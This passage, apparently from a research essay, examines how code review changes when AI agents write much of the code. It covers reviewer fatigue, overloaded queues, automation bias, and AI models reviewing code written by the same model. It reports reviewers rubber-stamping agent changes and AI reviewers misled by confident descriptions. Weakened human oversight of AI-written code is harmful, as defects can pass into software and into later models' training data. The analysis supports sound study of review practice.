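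A trial with working maintainers and changes written by current AI agents could settle most of this. The maintainers would agree in advance to review a mix of sound and defective changes to their own projects without knowing which were which, and the organisers would make sure that no planted defect was merged. The defects should be ones that agents produce in practice and that pass the project's tests. The trial would measure d and f for the same reviewers, and could do so separately for boundary mistakes, security flaws and needless code. Measuring a detection rate of 21% to within five percentage points would take about 255 reviews for each type of defect, nearly eight times the number of people who reviewed without security instructions in the 2022 experiment.

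## What happens to review when the volume of code rises

In most of the experiments with planted defects, participants reviewed one short change with no others waiting, but a maintainer of a popular project may have hundreds of open pull requests. More code can lower the detection rate because reviewers lose attention partway through a large change, or because a project receives more changes than its reviewers have time to read. Splitting a 1,000-line change into ten smaller ones may keep reviewers alert, but it also adds nine requests to the queue.

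### Attention within one review

The clearest experimental evidence on attention comes from *First Come First Served*. Fregnan and colleagues put a discount bug and a shipping bug in a set of five files, one in the first file and the other in the last, and chose the order at random for each participant. Participants had 64% lower odds of finding the discount bug when its file came last. The position of the shipping bug made no difference.

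A 64% fall in the odds of finding the discount bug means a smaller fall in the share of participants who found it. Overall, 49% found it. If the two groups were the same size, about 61% found it when its file came first and about 37% when it came last.

The files had only 44 to 63 lines each, so attention can fall long before a reviewer has spent hours reading. Participants also kept the last file on screen for less time than the first. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people may pay less attention to whatever comes later in a sequence, or that the earlier files may use up their working memory. Neither explains why position mattered for only one bug. Perhaps a missing "break" is easy to notice even when reading quickly, while the discount bug shows up only when the reviewer compares the code with the comment above it, but this is a guess based on only two bugs.

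Reviewers of real projects behave similarly. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files nearer the top of the list received more comments, even after Fregnan and colleagues accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for an effect on bugs. They collected 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects in five programming languages. Each additional file in a request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. This effect compounds, so if a file in a two-file request had a 30% chance of a comment, a similar file in a twelve-file request would have a chance of about 15%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a reviewer who writes three comments on every request will leave more files without one when the request is large. A reviewer may also have read an uncommented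 file carefully and found nothing wrong.

The link between file position and bugs is much weaker. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in position 30, an association that Rahman and colleagues call modest. Something other than reviewer fatigue may explain it. Only requests with at least 30 files have a file in position 30, and changes that large may be riskier anyway. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so position also depends on how a project names its folders. A later fix to a file also doesn't prove that the reviewed change introduced the bug.

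Two further results make it hard to treat comments as a measure of how well reviewers detect problems. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a later fix. Requests with around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, below both very small and very large ones. If fatigue alone explained the differences, the smallest requests would have had the lowest rate.

The familiar advice to review no more than about 400 lines at a time rests on older and weaker evidence, a study of reviews at Cisco published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. SmartBear counted the defects that reviewers reported per thousand lines. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study can't show what share of them reviewers found.

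Reviewers' attention seems to fall during a review, but the measured effect on later bugs is small. A review tool might reduce that effect fairly easily by showing the riskiest files first instead of in alphabetical order. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers thought alphabetical order was the best way to go through a change.

### When a queue outgrows its reviewers

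A long queue doesn't lower the detection rate by itself. The effect depends on how reviewers respond. Suppose that a project's reviewers have time to read 100 requests a week properly, and that they then catch 50% of the defective changes and reject 10% of the sound ones. The volume doubles to 200 requests a week, 30% of them defective. The table compares four responses:

| Response | Defective changes merged | Sound changes merged | Defective share |
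|---|---|---|---|
| Review 100 properly and let the other 100 wait | 15 | 63 | 19% |
| Review all 200 in half the time, catching 30% of defects | 42 | 126 | 25% |
| Review 100 properly and merge the other 100 unread | 45 | 133 | 25% |
| Review 100 properly and close the other 100 unread | 15 | 63 | 19% |

Although the 30% figure is invented, the example shows that delaying reviews or rejecting contributions unread can keep the merged code as good as it was before, though both are worse for contributors. Hurrying reviews or merging code unread puts more defects into the training pool. The effect on successor models therefore depends on which of these responses real projects choose.

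### Overloaded or pushing back?

The largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work for companies. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the two economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but did not significantly raise the number of completed tasks. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

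A November version of the study covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), pull requests rose by 35.7%, and completed tasks rose by 13.7%, a borderline result. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. A French news article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports a smaller rise in review time, 49%, and says that requests for revisions almost doubled. Those figures seem to come from an earlier version.

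Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that the gains from AI shrink at later stages of production that depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so producing more code with AI does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

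The longer wait shows that the queue grew, but the detection rate could have risen or fallen. Woodruff thinks that more code is arriving, some of it worse, and that reviewers are catching the problems and returning the code to its authors. A few days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to rising volume by rubber-stamping changes, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper. Extra comments and longer reviews are hard to reconcile with widespread rubber-stamping.

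Reviewers can send back more changes while catching a smaller share of the defects. Suppose that 20% of changes are defective, and that reviewers catch half of these and never reject sound code. They send back 10% of all changes, and 11% of the merged changes are defective. If the submitted code stays the same and reviewers start to catch every defect, they send back 20% and the merged code has no defects. They also send back 20% if the defective share of submissions rises to 50% and they catch only 40% of the defective changes, but then 38% of the merged changes are defective.

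The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is the best evidence against the bleaker case. Since developers were submitting more code, this probably means fewer reported bugs per change. But the measure is limited because some bugs take months to surface. Woodruff adds that companies paying for this kind of analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on production failures.

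Companies also have a reason to weaken review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A company could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting people approve changes they haven't read. As Woodruff points out, approval times would fall in both cases, so managers who watch only approval times couldn't tell which had happened.

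Records from one company point more towards overload. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests as before, automated tools reviewed more requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment.

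Yet the rate at which developers later reverted (undid) or fixed merged changes stayed flat. The changes people approved without comment may have been sound, the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or better AI models may have submitted fewer defects. Some missed defects may also not have surfaced yet. At a constant rate, doubling the number of merged changes would roughly double the number of faulty ones the company has to deal with. For a successor model trained on this code, the share of changes that are faulty matters more than their number, and there is no sign here that the share rose.

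Public repositories matter more for training data, and the evidence from them is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, as agent use spread, this had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-authored requests. But for 40.1% of agent-authored requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-authored requests. Whether agent-authored code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as independent. The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

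### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers directly. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now:

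| Experience in review | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows an improvement, perhaps because AI tools write fuller descriptions. The other rows suggest that reviewers are under growing strain from both larger changes and more of them. In related questions, 56% agreed that review drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

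Newman and colleagues also describe extra work for reviewers that counts of pull requests don't measure. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it. They could skim a routine change from a careful colleague and save their attention for a beginner's. They can't rely on this when they don't know how much of the code the colleague has read, and one interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's. Reviewing this closely takes more time per change, and the number of changes is also rising.

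Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This could make review better at stopping pointless features and worse at stopping small errors, such as a date search that leaves out the last day. Little is lost if AI tools and tests catch those errors instead. Otherwise, an average detection rate would hide the change, because reviewers would be catching more of one kind of defect and fewer of the other.

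These are all self-reports from people at one company, who may misjudge how thorough they used to be. About 9% of the developers the researchers emailed gave usable responses. Developers who felt overloaded may have been more likely to respond because the topic mattered to them, or less likely because they were too busy.

### AI reviewers and the human workload

An obvious response to a growing queue is to let an AI system review each change first. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said that it had made them faster. But respondents who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that people turn to these tools because they are overloaded, so the difference doesn't mean that the tools add to the load.

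Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, tried to isolate the effect of adopting GitHub Copilot's reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers of Python projects who started using it with others who had not yet adopted it or never did. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bot accounts kept rising.

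Human requests were merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to be merged than one without a Copilot review. Bot requests were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them. This is weak evidence about coding agents, because most of the bots followed fixed rules, for example to carry out routine maintenance. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were agents, and they opened 1.7% of all requests. Code that a person generated with an agent and submitted from their own account counts as human here.

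The study also cannot fully rule out that rising workload led to adoption. Maintainers chose when to start using the tool, and those who expected a busy month would have had good reason to switch it on. That would also produce a jump in the first month that soon faded. Xu and colleagues think it more likely that fast, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. If so, an AI reviewer saves time on each change but attracts more changes, and maintainers, who still make the final decision, end up with at least as much to do.

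### Apache DataFusion in 2026

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, has been receiving pull requests faster than it can review them. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours.

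If a project finishes requests at a steady rate, the average wait in weeks is roughly the number of open requests divided by the number finished each week. At a hypothetical 50 a week, a queue of 300 means a six-week wait and a queue of 500 means a ten-week wait. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, reports taking weeks to reply to long-standing contributors and making slow progress on larger projects, such as a better way to order database joins. The queue therefore delayed work by the people most likely to submit good code.

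Some reviewers also lowered their standards. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve requests, seemingly only because a coding agent approved them, and that this has harmed code quality. This is one maintainer's impression and includes no count of defects, but it suggests that overload led to hurried reviews as well as delays.

DataFusion then limited contributors without write access (permission to change the project directly) to three open requests at a time, not counting drafts. The project now turns away agents that work without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers more readily close requests from prolific accounts whose owners ignore comments or paste in an agent's replies. Automatic tests had taken more than seven hours to start on some days, so the project moved contributors' tests to their own GitHub accounts.

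Lamb now also goes through approved requests before they are merged and asks for changes far more often. One request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 that clearly showed the new behaviour. In another case, several authors submitted separate patches for similar database queries, and each patch led to new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and started work on a general solution. Each patch could have seemed reasonable on its own, so somebody needed time to look at them together to catch the problem.

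The number of open requests was still rising on 1 December. A limit per account doesn't cap the total when the number of accounts keeps growing. With a limit of three, 100 contributors can have 300 requests open, and 200 can have 600.

### What limits protect and what they cost

Limits exist because an agent can write a change in minutes that takes a person much longer to review. Without them, a contributor can submit another change and leave almost all the work to reviewers. With a limit of three, submitting a weak change means holding back a better one. If contributors respond by submitting only their best work, reviewers start with better code. If this cut the defective share of submissions from 30% to 20%, the defective share of code merged by the careful reviewers in the earlier example would fall from 19% to 12%.

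Many reviewers see low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as a problem. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called them a minor issue or a major problem, and 25.9% called them a major problem.

But a limit on people without write access mostly affects newcomers, including careful ones. Lamb's priorities for review put newcomers at a further disadvantage by favouring people who use the software, people who have contributed before, requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. A student with a new account and a correct fix would come last on nearly all of these criteria. Lamb acknowledges a "chicken-and-egg problem", since newcomers need reviews to build the record that would get them reviews, but expects motivated people to find a way.

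A project that stops reviewing newcomers' work saves attention now but may have fewer reviewers in a few years. Chen and Stratton found, according to Woodruff, that people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, so a team's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. Open-source projects have traditionally gained such people by reviewing what newcomers submit. However, Lamb says that comments on AI-generated requests often get unedited AI replies within minutes, and doubts that contributors learn much from such exchanges. If they don't, reviewing those requests would do little to train new maintainers.

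Limits also can't keep all rejected code out of training data. An author whose request is closed can still publish the code in a personal copy of the project. The Stack v3 removes near-duplicates, which should drop most such copies in favour of the better-known original. But a wholly new file has no original, so it could remain in the dataset even though no reviewer accepted it.

### Measuring detection under load

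None of these studies measures the share of defects that reviewers catch at different workloads. Comments, review times and later bug fixes all depend on how many defects the submitted code contained, which changes as agents spread and improve. The closest evidence is probably Kononenko and colleagues' finding at Mozilla that longer review queues were associated with more missed bugs, but the changes submitted during busy periods may simply have been riskier.

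A trial with working maintainers, like the one suggested for measuring detection rates, could separate the two if it also varied the workload. Each maintainer would get a short queue in some weeks and a long one in others, in random order, with the same kinds of planted defect in both. The organisers would need about 385 reviews of defective changes at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, and more if each maintainer contributed several reviews. The false rejection rate could also change with workload, because a hurried reviewer might reject more changes, whether sound or defective.

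Companies could get a rougher answer from records they already have. For each reviewer, they could check whether changes approved on busy days later needed fixes more often than those approved on quiet days, matching the changes by size, author and part of the code. Comparing reviewers with themselves would remove differences in skill, and the matching would remove some of the differences between busy and quiet periods. The comparison would still miss defects nobody had noticed.

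## Whether reviewers defer to AI as author and as fellow reviewer

Overloaded reviewers have good reason to let AI do some of the checking. They may read AI-written code less closely because they expect it to be right, or rely on an AI reviewer's comments instead of looking for problems themselves. Either habit can lower the detection rate. But an AI reviewer can raise the rate if it finds more bugs than the person would have found alone, even if the person follows it blindly.

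### Missed errors and wrong advice

Automation bias first drew attention in aviation and process control, where people supervise autopilots and industrial plants. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and say it can lead people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions.

People who over-rely on a machine can make *omission errors*, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, where they follow its wrong advice. Suppose an AI reviewer criticises the variable names in the date search but doesn't mention the missing last day. A maintainer who gets the names fixed and merges the change has made an omission error. If the AI objects to a time-zone conversion that the search needs, and the maintainer has it removed, the maintainer has made a commission error. Omission errors lower the detection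 rate d. Commission errors can also lower d, when an AI approves faulty code, or raise the false rejection rate f, when it objects to sound code.

The experiment in *Automation* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. The omission errors came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. But people with the aid did slightly better on the events where it worked properly. An aid can therefore help on average while making people worse at catching the problems it misses. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such research, adds that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a maintainer with hundreds of open pull requests.

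### When reviewers know that AI wrote the code

Earlier studies mostly found that software engineers were suspicious of AI rather than deferential to it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written than when they were labeled as human-written. It also cites a 2025 study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost none of this prejudice.

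Butler and colleagues tested whether the prejudice persists where almost everybody uses AI. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, and 97.8% of them used AI to write code at least occasionally. In the commit message, the researchers told them at random either that AI had helped with the code or that it hadn't. This made no detectable difference to how they rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. However, they gave identical code higher ratings when it seemed to come from a principal engineer rather than an entry-level one.

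This is fairly good evidence that labeling code as AI-assisted no longer changes reviewers' opinions much in such a company. It is weaker evidence about whether the label affects how well reviewers detect bugs. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers compared ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs people found. They also didn't check whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI. That sentence described a human author with an AI assistant, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote and submitted by itself.

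Deference could also develop slowly, as a reviewer sees agent-authored changes repeatedly work out. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone.

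Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than earned trust does. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and the researchers think people with well-founded trust would have kept inspecting the code as carefully as before. But an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if agents wrote better code as the year went on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time.

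A rising approval rate can affect training data very differently depending on why it rises. Suppose that 30% of an agent's changes are defective, and that reviewers catch half of the defective changes and reject 10% of the sound ones. They approve 78% of all changes. The approval rate rises to 84% if the reviewers become careless and catch only 30% of defective changes. It also rises to 84% if the reviewers stay as careful as before and only 15% of the agent's changes are defective. In the first case, 25% of the merged changes are defective, and in the second, 9% are.

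### What an AI's comments do to a reviewer

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes in the most detail how people use an AI reviewer's comments. In its experiment, 29 professional developers completed 72 reviews of small programs, such as a stopwatch and a number converter, which contained 48 planted issues in total. In one of the three conditions, developers had no AI help and found a median of 50% of the planted issues.

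In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, they started with comments from ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete them. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote comments that identified every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that an AI had generated the review. This simulated a near-perfect AI reviewer, which didn't exist at the time.

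| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Planted issues found | Different lines that drew a comment, across 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 7.7 | 50% (median) | 484 |
| ChatGPT's own review | 11.8 | 50% (median) | 371 |
| Near-perfect review, presented as AI-generated | 9.6 | Usually 100% | 407 |

According to the paper, developers kept an average of 89% of the issues the AI raised. For ChatGPT's own reviews, the average counts suggest a rate of about 81% (7.1 of 8.8 issues). In the near-perfect condition, developers kept essentially all of the issues.

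ChatGPT's comments made reviews longer but not better. Developers who started from them reported more low-severity issues but no more of the planted ones, which independent developers rated as the most serious. They also concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed to. Developers who worked without ChatGPT commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from each other, so several of them together would have covered more of the program.

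The results look like omission errors. ChatGPT had already found 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had then found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, the final reviews would have contained about 71%. Instead they contained about 50%, so the developers found only about one in seven of the issues ChatGPT had missed. This comparison may somewhat overstate the effect, because the issues ChatGPT missed could also have been harder for people to find. One of them was a serious bug in the number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

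Still, ChatGPT's help replaced part of the developers' own search without changing the total they found. With only 24 reviews in each condition, this result is uncertain. The paper's statistical model is compatible with anything from half to twice the odds of finding a planted issue when ChatGPT helps. If developers found 50% of the issues alone, the true figure with ChatGPT could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%.

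Neither kind of AI review saved time, even when it listed every planted issue, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The researchers suggest showing the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. This should add little time, since seeing the comments earlier didn't make developers faster.

The experiment doesn't show how often people follow wrong advice, because the near-perfect review contained no mistakes and most of ChatGPT's additional comments were about minor matters of opinion. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) came closer to an actual merge decision in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. In May 2025, they asked 34 people with programming experience, about half of whom worked as developers, to accept or reject nine small changes to a Python project, each with a recommendation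 from GPT-4o.

| What participants saw | Decisions that matched the AI's | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept" or "reject" only | 67% | 3.41 |
| The recommendation and a list of reasons | 89% | 3.77 |
| The recommendation, the reasons, and explanations attached to the code | 77% | 3.99 |

People followed the AI most often when it gave plausible reasons without much detail. When its explanations were attached to particular lines, they trusted it more but agreed with it less often, although the difference in agreement could be due to chance. All the participants who expressed doubts about the AI's reasoning had seen the most detailed version. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives people something to disagree with.

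The AI's recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so participants who followed it were right by that standard, and the 89% is weak evidence of automation bias. The experiment also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same decision anyway. It does show that the form of the advice can change people's decisions even when the advice itself stays the same. Gao and colleagues propose adding flawed recommendations in a future study to test whether a list of reasons makes wrong advice equally persuasive. If it does, reviewers would need more than the AI's own account to tell good advice from bad.

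The evidence on whether reviewers follow wrong AI advice in real projects is little more than testimony, such as Lamb's impression that some DataFusion maintainers approve whatever a coding agent has approved.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people took part in reviewing 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, AI systems alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

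These figures partly reflect which projects use agents. A small project may review nothing, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore also compared agents' and people's requests within a set of projects that had both:

| | Agents' requests, all projects | Agents' requests, matched projects | People's requests, matched projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
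| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Review by people only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Review by both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

In the matched projects, agents' requests went unreviewed slightly less often than people's. A person took part in the review about equally often, in 30% of agents' requests and 31% of people's. The main difference was that on agents' requests, people usually commented alongside an AI reviewer, and 26% of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's requests. So there is no sign here that maintainers ignore a change because an agent wrote it. But they more often review such a change alongside an AI reviewer, and *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* found that people in that situation look mainly at the places the AI flags.

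Outside the matched projects, 74% of agents' requests had no recorded review. Much of the 61% therefore comes from projects where review may be rare for everyone. The comparison within projects is fairer, though Duma and colleagues didn't adjust it for the changes' size or difficulty.

A change with no recorded review may still have been reviewed. A maintainer can read it, find nothing wrong and press "Merge" without writing a word. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they had no way to identify such silent checks. The developer who started the agent may also have read the code in an editor before the request existed, or discussed it with a colleague in a chat. On the other hand, the comments counted as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), which people can write without having read anything. The records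 are therefore better evidence of how reviewers and agents interact than of how carefully anybody read the code.

Agents now also review each other's work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) used the signatures and account names that coding agents leave to identify 2.8 million agent-authored pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. An identifiable AI reviewer had commented on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. This is far below the share in Duma and colleagues' data, probably because that sample contained only projects with at least 100 stars and the two teams recognised AI reviewers differently. The number of agent-authored requests with comments from an AI reviewer rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

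In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Most of these were GitHub Copilot reviewing Copilot. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other agents, so the comment counts give no evidence that it reviewed its own code more leniently. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and more comments don't mean more bugs found.

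The greater risk is that author and reviewer make the same mistakes. If a model leaves out the last day because it gets a library's date comparison wrong, it may make the same error when reviewing the code. Using a different product may not help, since two products can run the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test this, because public records rarely identify the model and don't list which defects were present. They also couldn't see whether a person had reviewed the same requests.

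AI reviewers seem to leave the final decision to others, at least formally. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) studied 3,109 agent-authored pull requests with review comments. In the 281 where only AI tools commented, none of the tools formally approved the request or asked for changes. Projects merged 45% of these, compared with 68% of the 1,176 where only people commented and none of them made a formal decision.

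Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference partly to noisy comments. Of the 98 requests that received only AI comments and closed without a merge, 60% had few comments about matters such as crashes, security or design. But the researchers didn't examine the comments on merged requests, so we don't know whether those were any less noisy. It seems at least as likely that maintainers ignored some requests because they didn't want the change, which left only the automatic tools to comment. The low merge rate suggests that AI comments alone aren't enough to get a change merged, but it doesn't show whether the merged changes were sound.

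### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Whether deference does harm depends on how good the AI is. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 public projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer had found the bug before the merge. In the other half, somebody found it only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change that introduced the bug, much as Kononenko and colleagues did at Mozilla.

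Each AI reviewer gets a copy of the project as it was at the time, with all later history removed. Its instructions don't mention that the change contains a bug. The reviewer lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models judge whether any finding identifies the known bug. The benchmark's headline figures count only the top five findings.

The best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed, at an average cost of about three dollars per review. It found 71.9% of all the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. GPT-4's 42% in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* is therefore a poor guide to current AI reviewers, although the planted issues there were different in kind.

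Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, so finding them took more knowledge of the rest of the system. The researchers calculate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Training data could explain some of the remainder, because the public bugs date from as far back as 2015 and a model may have seen their fixes during training, which can't have happened with the private code.

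AI reviewers can be too trusting as well. The researchers analysed the failures of six leading models. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all six approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both said it was correct. Across all tasks, the six models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed it correctly in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code. If agents write more confident descriptions of their changes than people do, AI reviewers could be misled more often.

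CRBugBench measures only whether AI reviewers find known bugs. It contains no correct changes, so it can't be used to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. Claude Opus 5 produced about six findings per review, and a person would still have to decide which of them justified delaying the change. Much of the code also predates coding agents, so the results may not apply to an AI reviewing code written by its own model.

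### Strengthening the gate or replacing it

The paper estimates that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the public bugs, compared with 71.9% for the AI alone and 50% for people alone. The 50% comes from building the benchmark out of roughly equal numbers of bugs that people caught and missed, so it is not a measured detection rate. The 82.1% is also calculated, by adding the 64.2% of missed bugs that the AI caught to all the bugs that people caught.

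That sum assumes that people still find everything they found before AI reviewers arrived. If they stop searching and act only on the AI's comments, the combined rate loses the ten percentage points that people would have added and falls to about 72%. This is still well above 50%, so by this measure, even complete deference to a strong AI reviewer would catch more bugs than people did alone. With a weaker AI, or on private code, people would add more, so deference would cause more bugs to be missed.

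Human and AI reviewers also tend to catch different problems. In CRBugBench, human reviewers were better than AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. If AI review replaces human review, merged code could crash less often but contain more duplicated functions and awkward designs, which a later model could learn from.

Replacing human judgement with an AI's also harms training data in a way that a detection rate doesn't measure. Yi and colleagues found that filtered models drift towards their judge's beliefs. A maintainer who only passes on an AI's opinion adds no judgement of their own, so the review resembles models reviewing their own work. The defects that get through would then be mostly those that current models can't recognise, and a successor model trained on them would be no better at recognising them. One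 person who understands why the date search is wrong can supply the judgement the models lack, but only if they look beyond the AI's comments.

So far, there is no clear sign that deferring to AI reviewers is harming projects. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, automated tools came to review more requests than people did, while the rate of later fixes stayed flat. On balance, AI review probably catches more ordinary bugs than it causes people to miss, at least with the best models of 2026. The evidence suggests that it makes people search less, but that evidence comes from one small experiment with a much weaker model. CRBugBench recommends leaving review entirely to AI only for narrow changes of little consequence, and keeping an accountable person in charge of the rest.

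A randomised trial could settle much of this. Working maintainers would review changes with no AI comments, with AI comments from the start, or with AI comments that appear only after they submit their own. Some changes would contain a defect that the AI had found. Others would contain a defect it had missed, to test for omission errors, or no defect but a mistaken objection from the AI, to test for commission errors. The organisers would need about 170 reviews of changes with missed defects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in how often maintainers find those defects.

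Researchers could also vary whether the model that reviewed a change was the one that wrote it, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose. If maintainers find the defects that the AI missed as often with its comments as without them, AI review strengthens human review. If they find far fewer when they see the comments before doing their own review, but not when they see them afterwards, projects could keep most of the benefit by showing the comments afterwards.

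## Whether merged AI code is worse than merged human code

Reviewers miss some defects in both human and AI-written code, so AI code raises the defect rate of the training pool only if merged AI code is worse than merged human code. Comparing proposed changes wouldn't settle this, because reviewers may be stricter with one group. Suppose that 20% of people's changes and 30% of agents' changes are defective, and that reviewers reject 10% of the sound changes from each group. If reviewers catch half of the people's defective changes, about 12% of merged human changes are defective. They would have to catch about 71% of the agents' defective changes for merged agent code to have the same defect rate.

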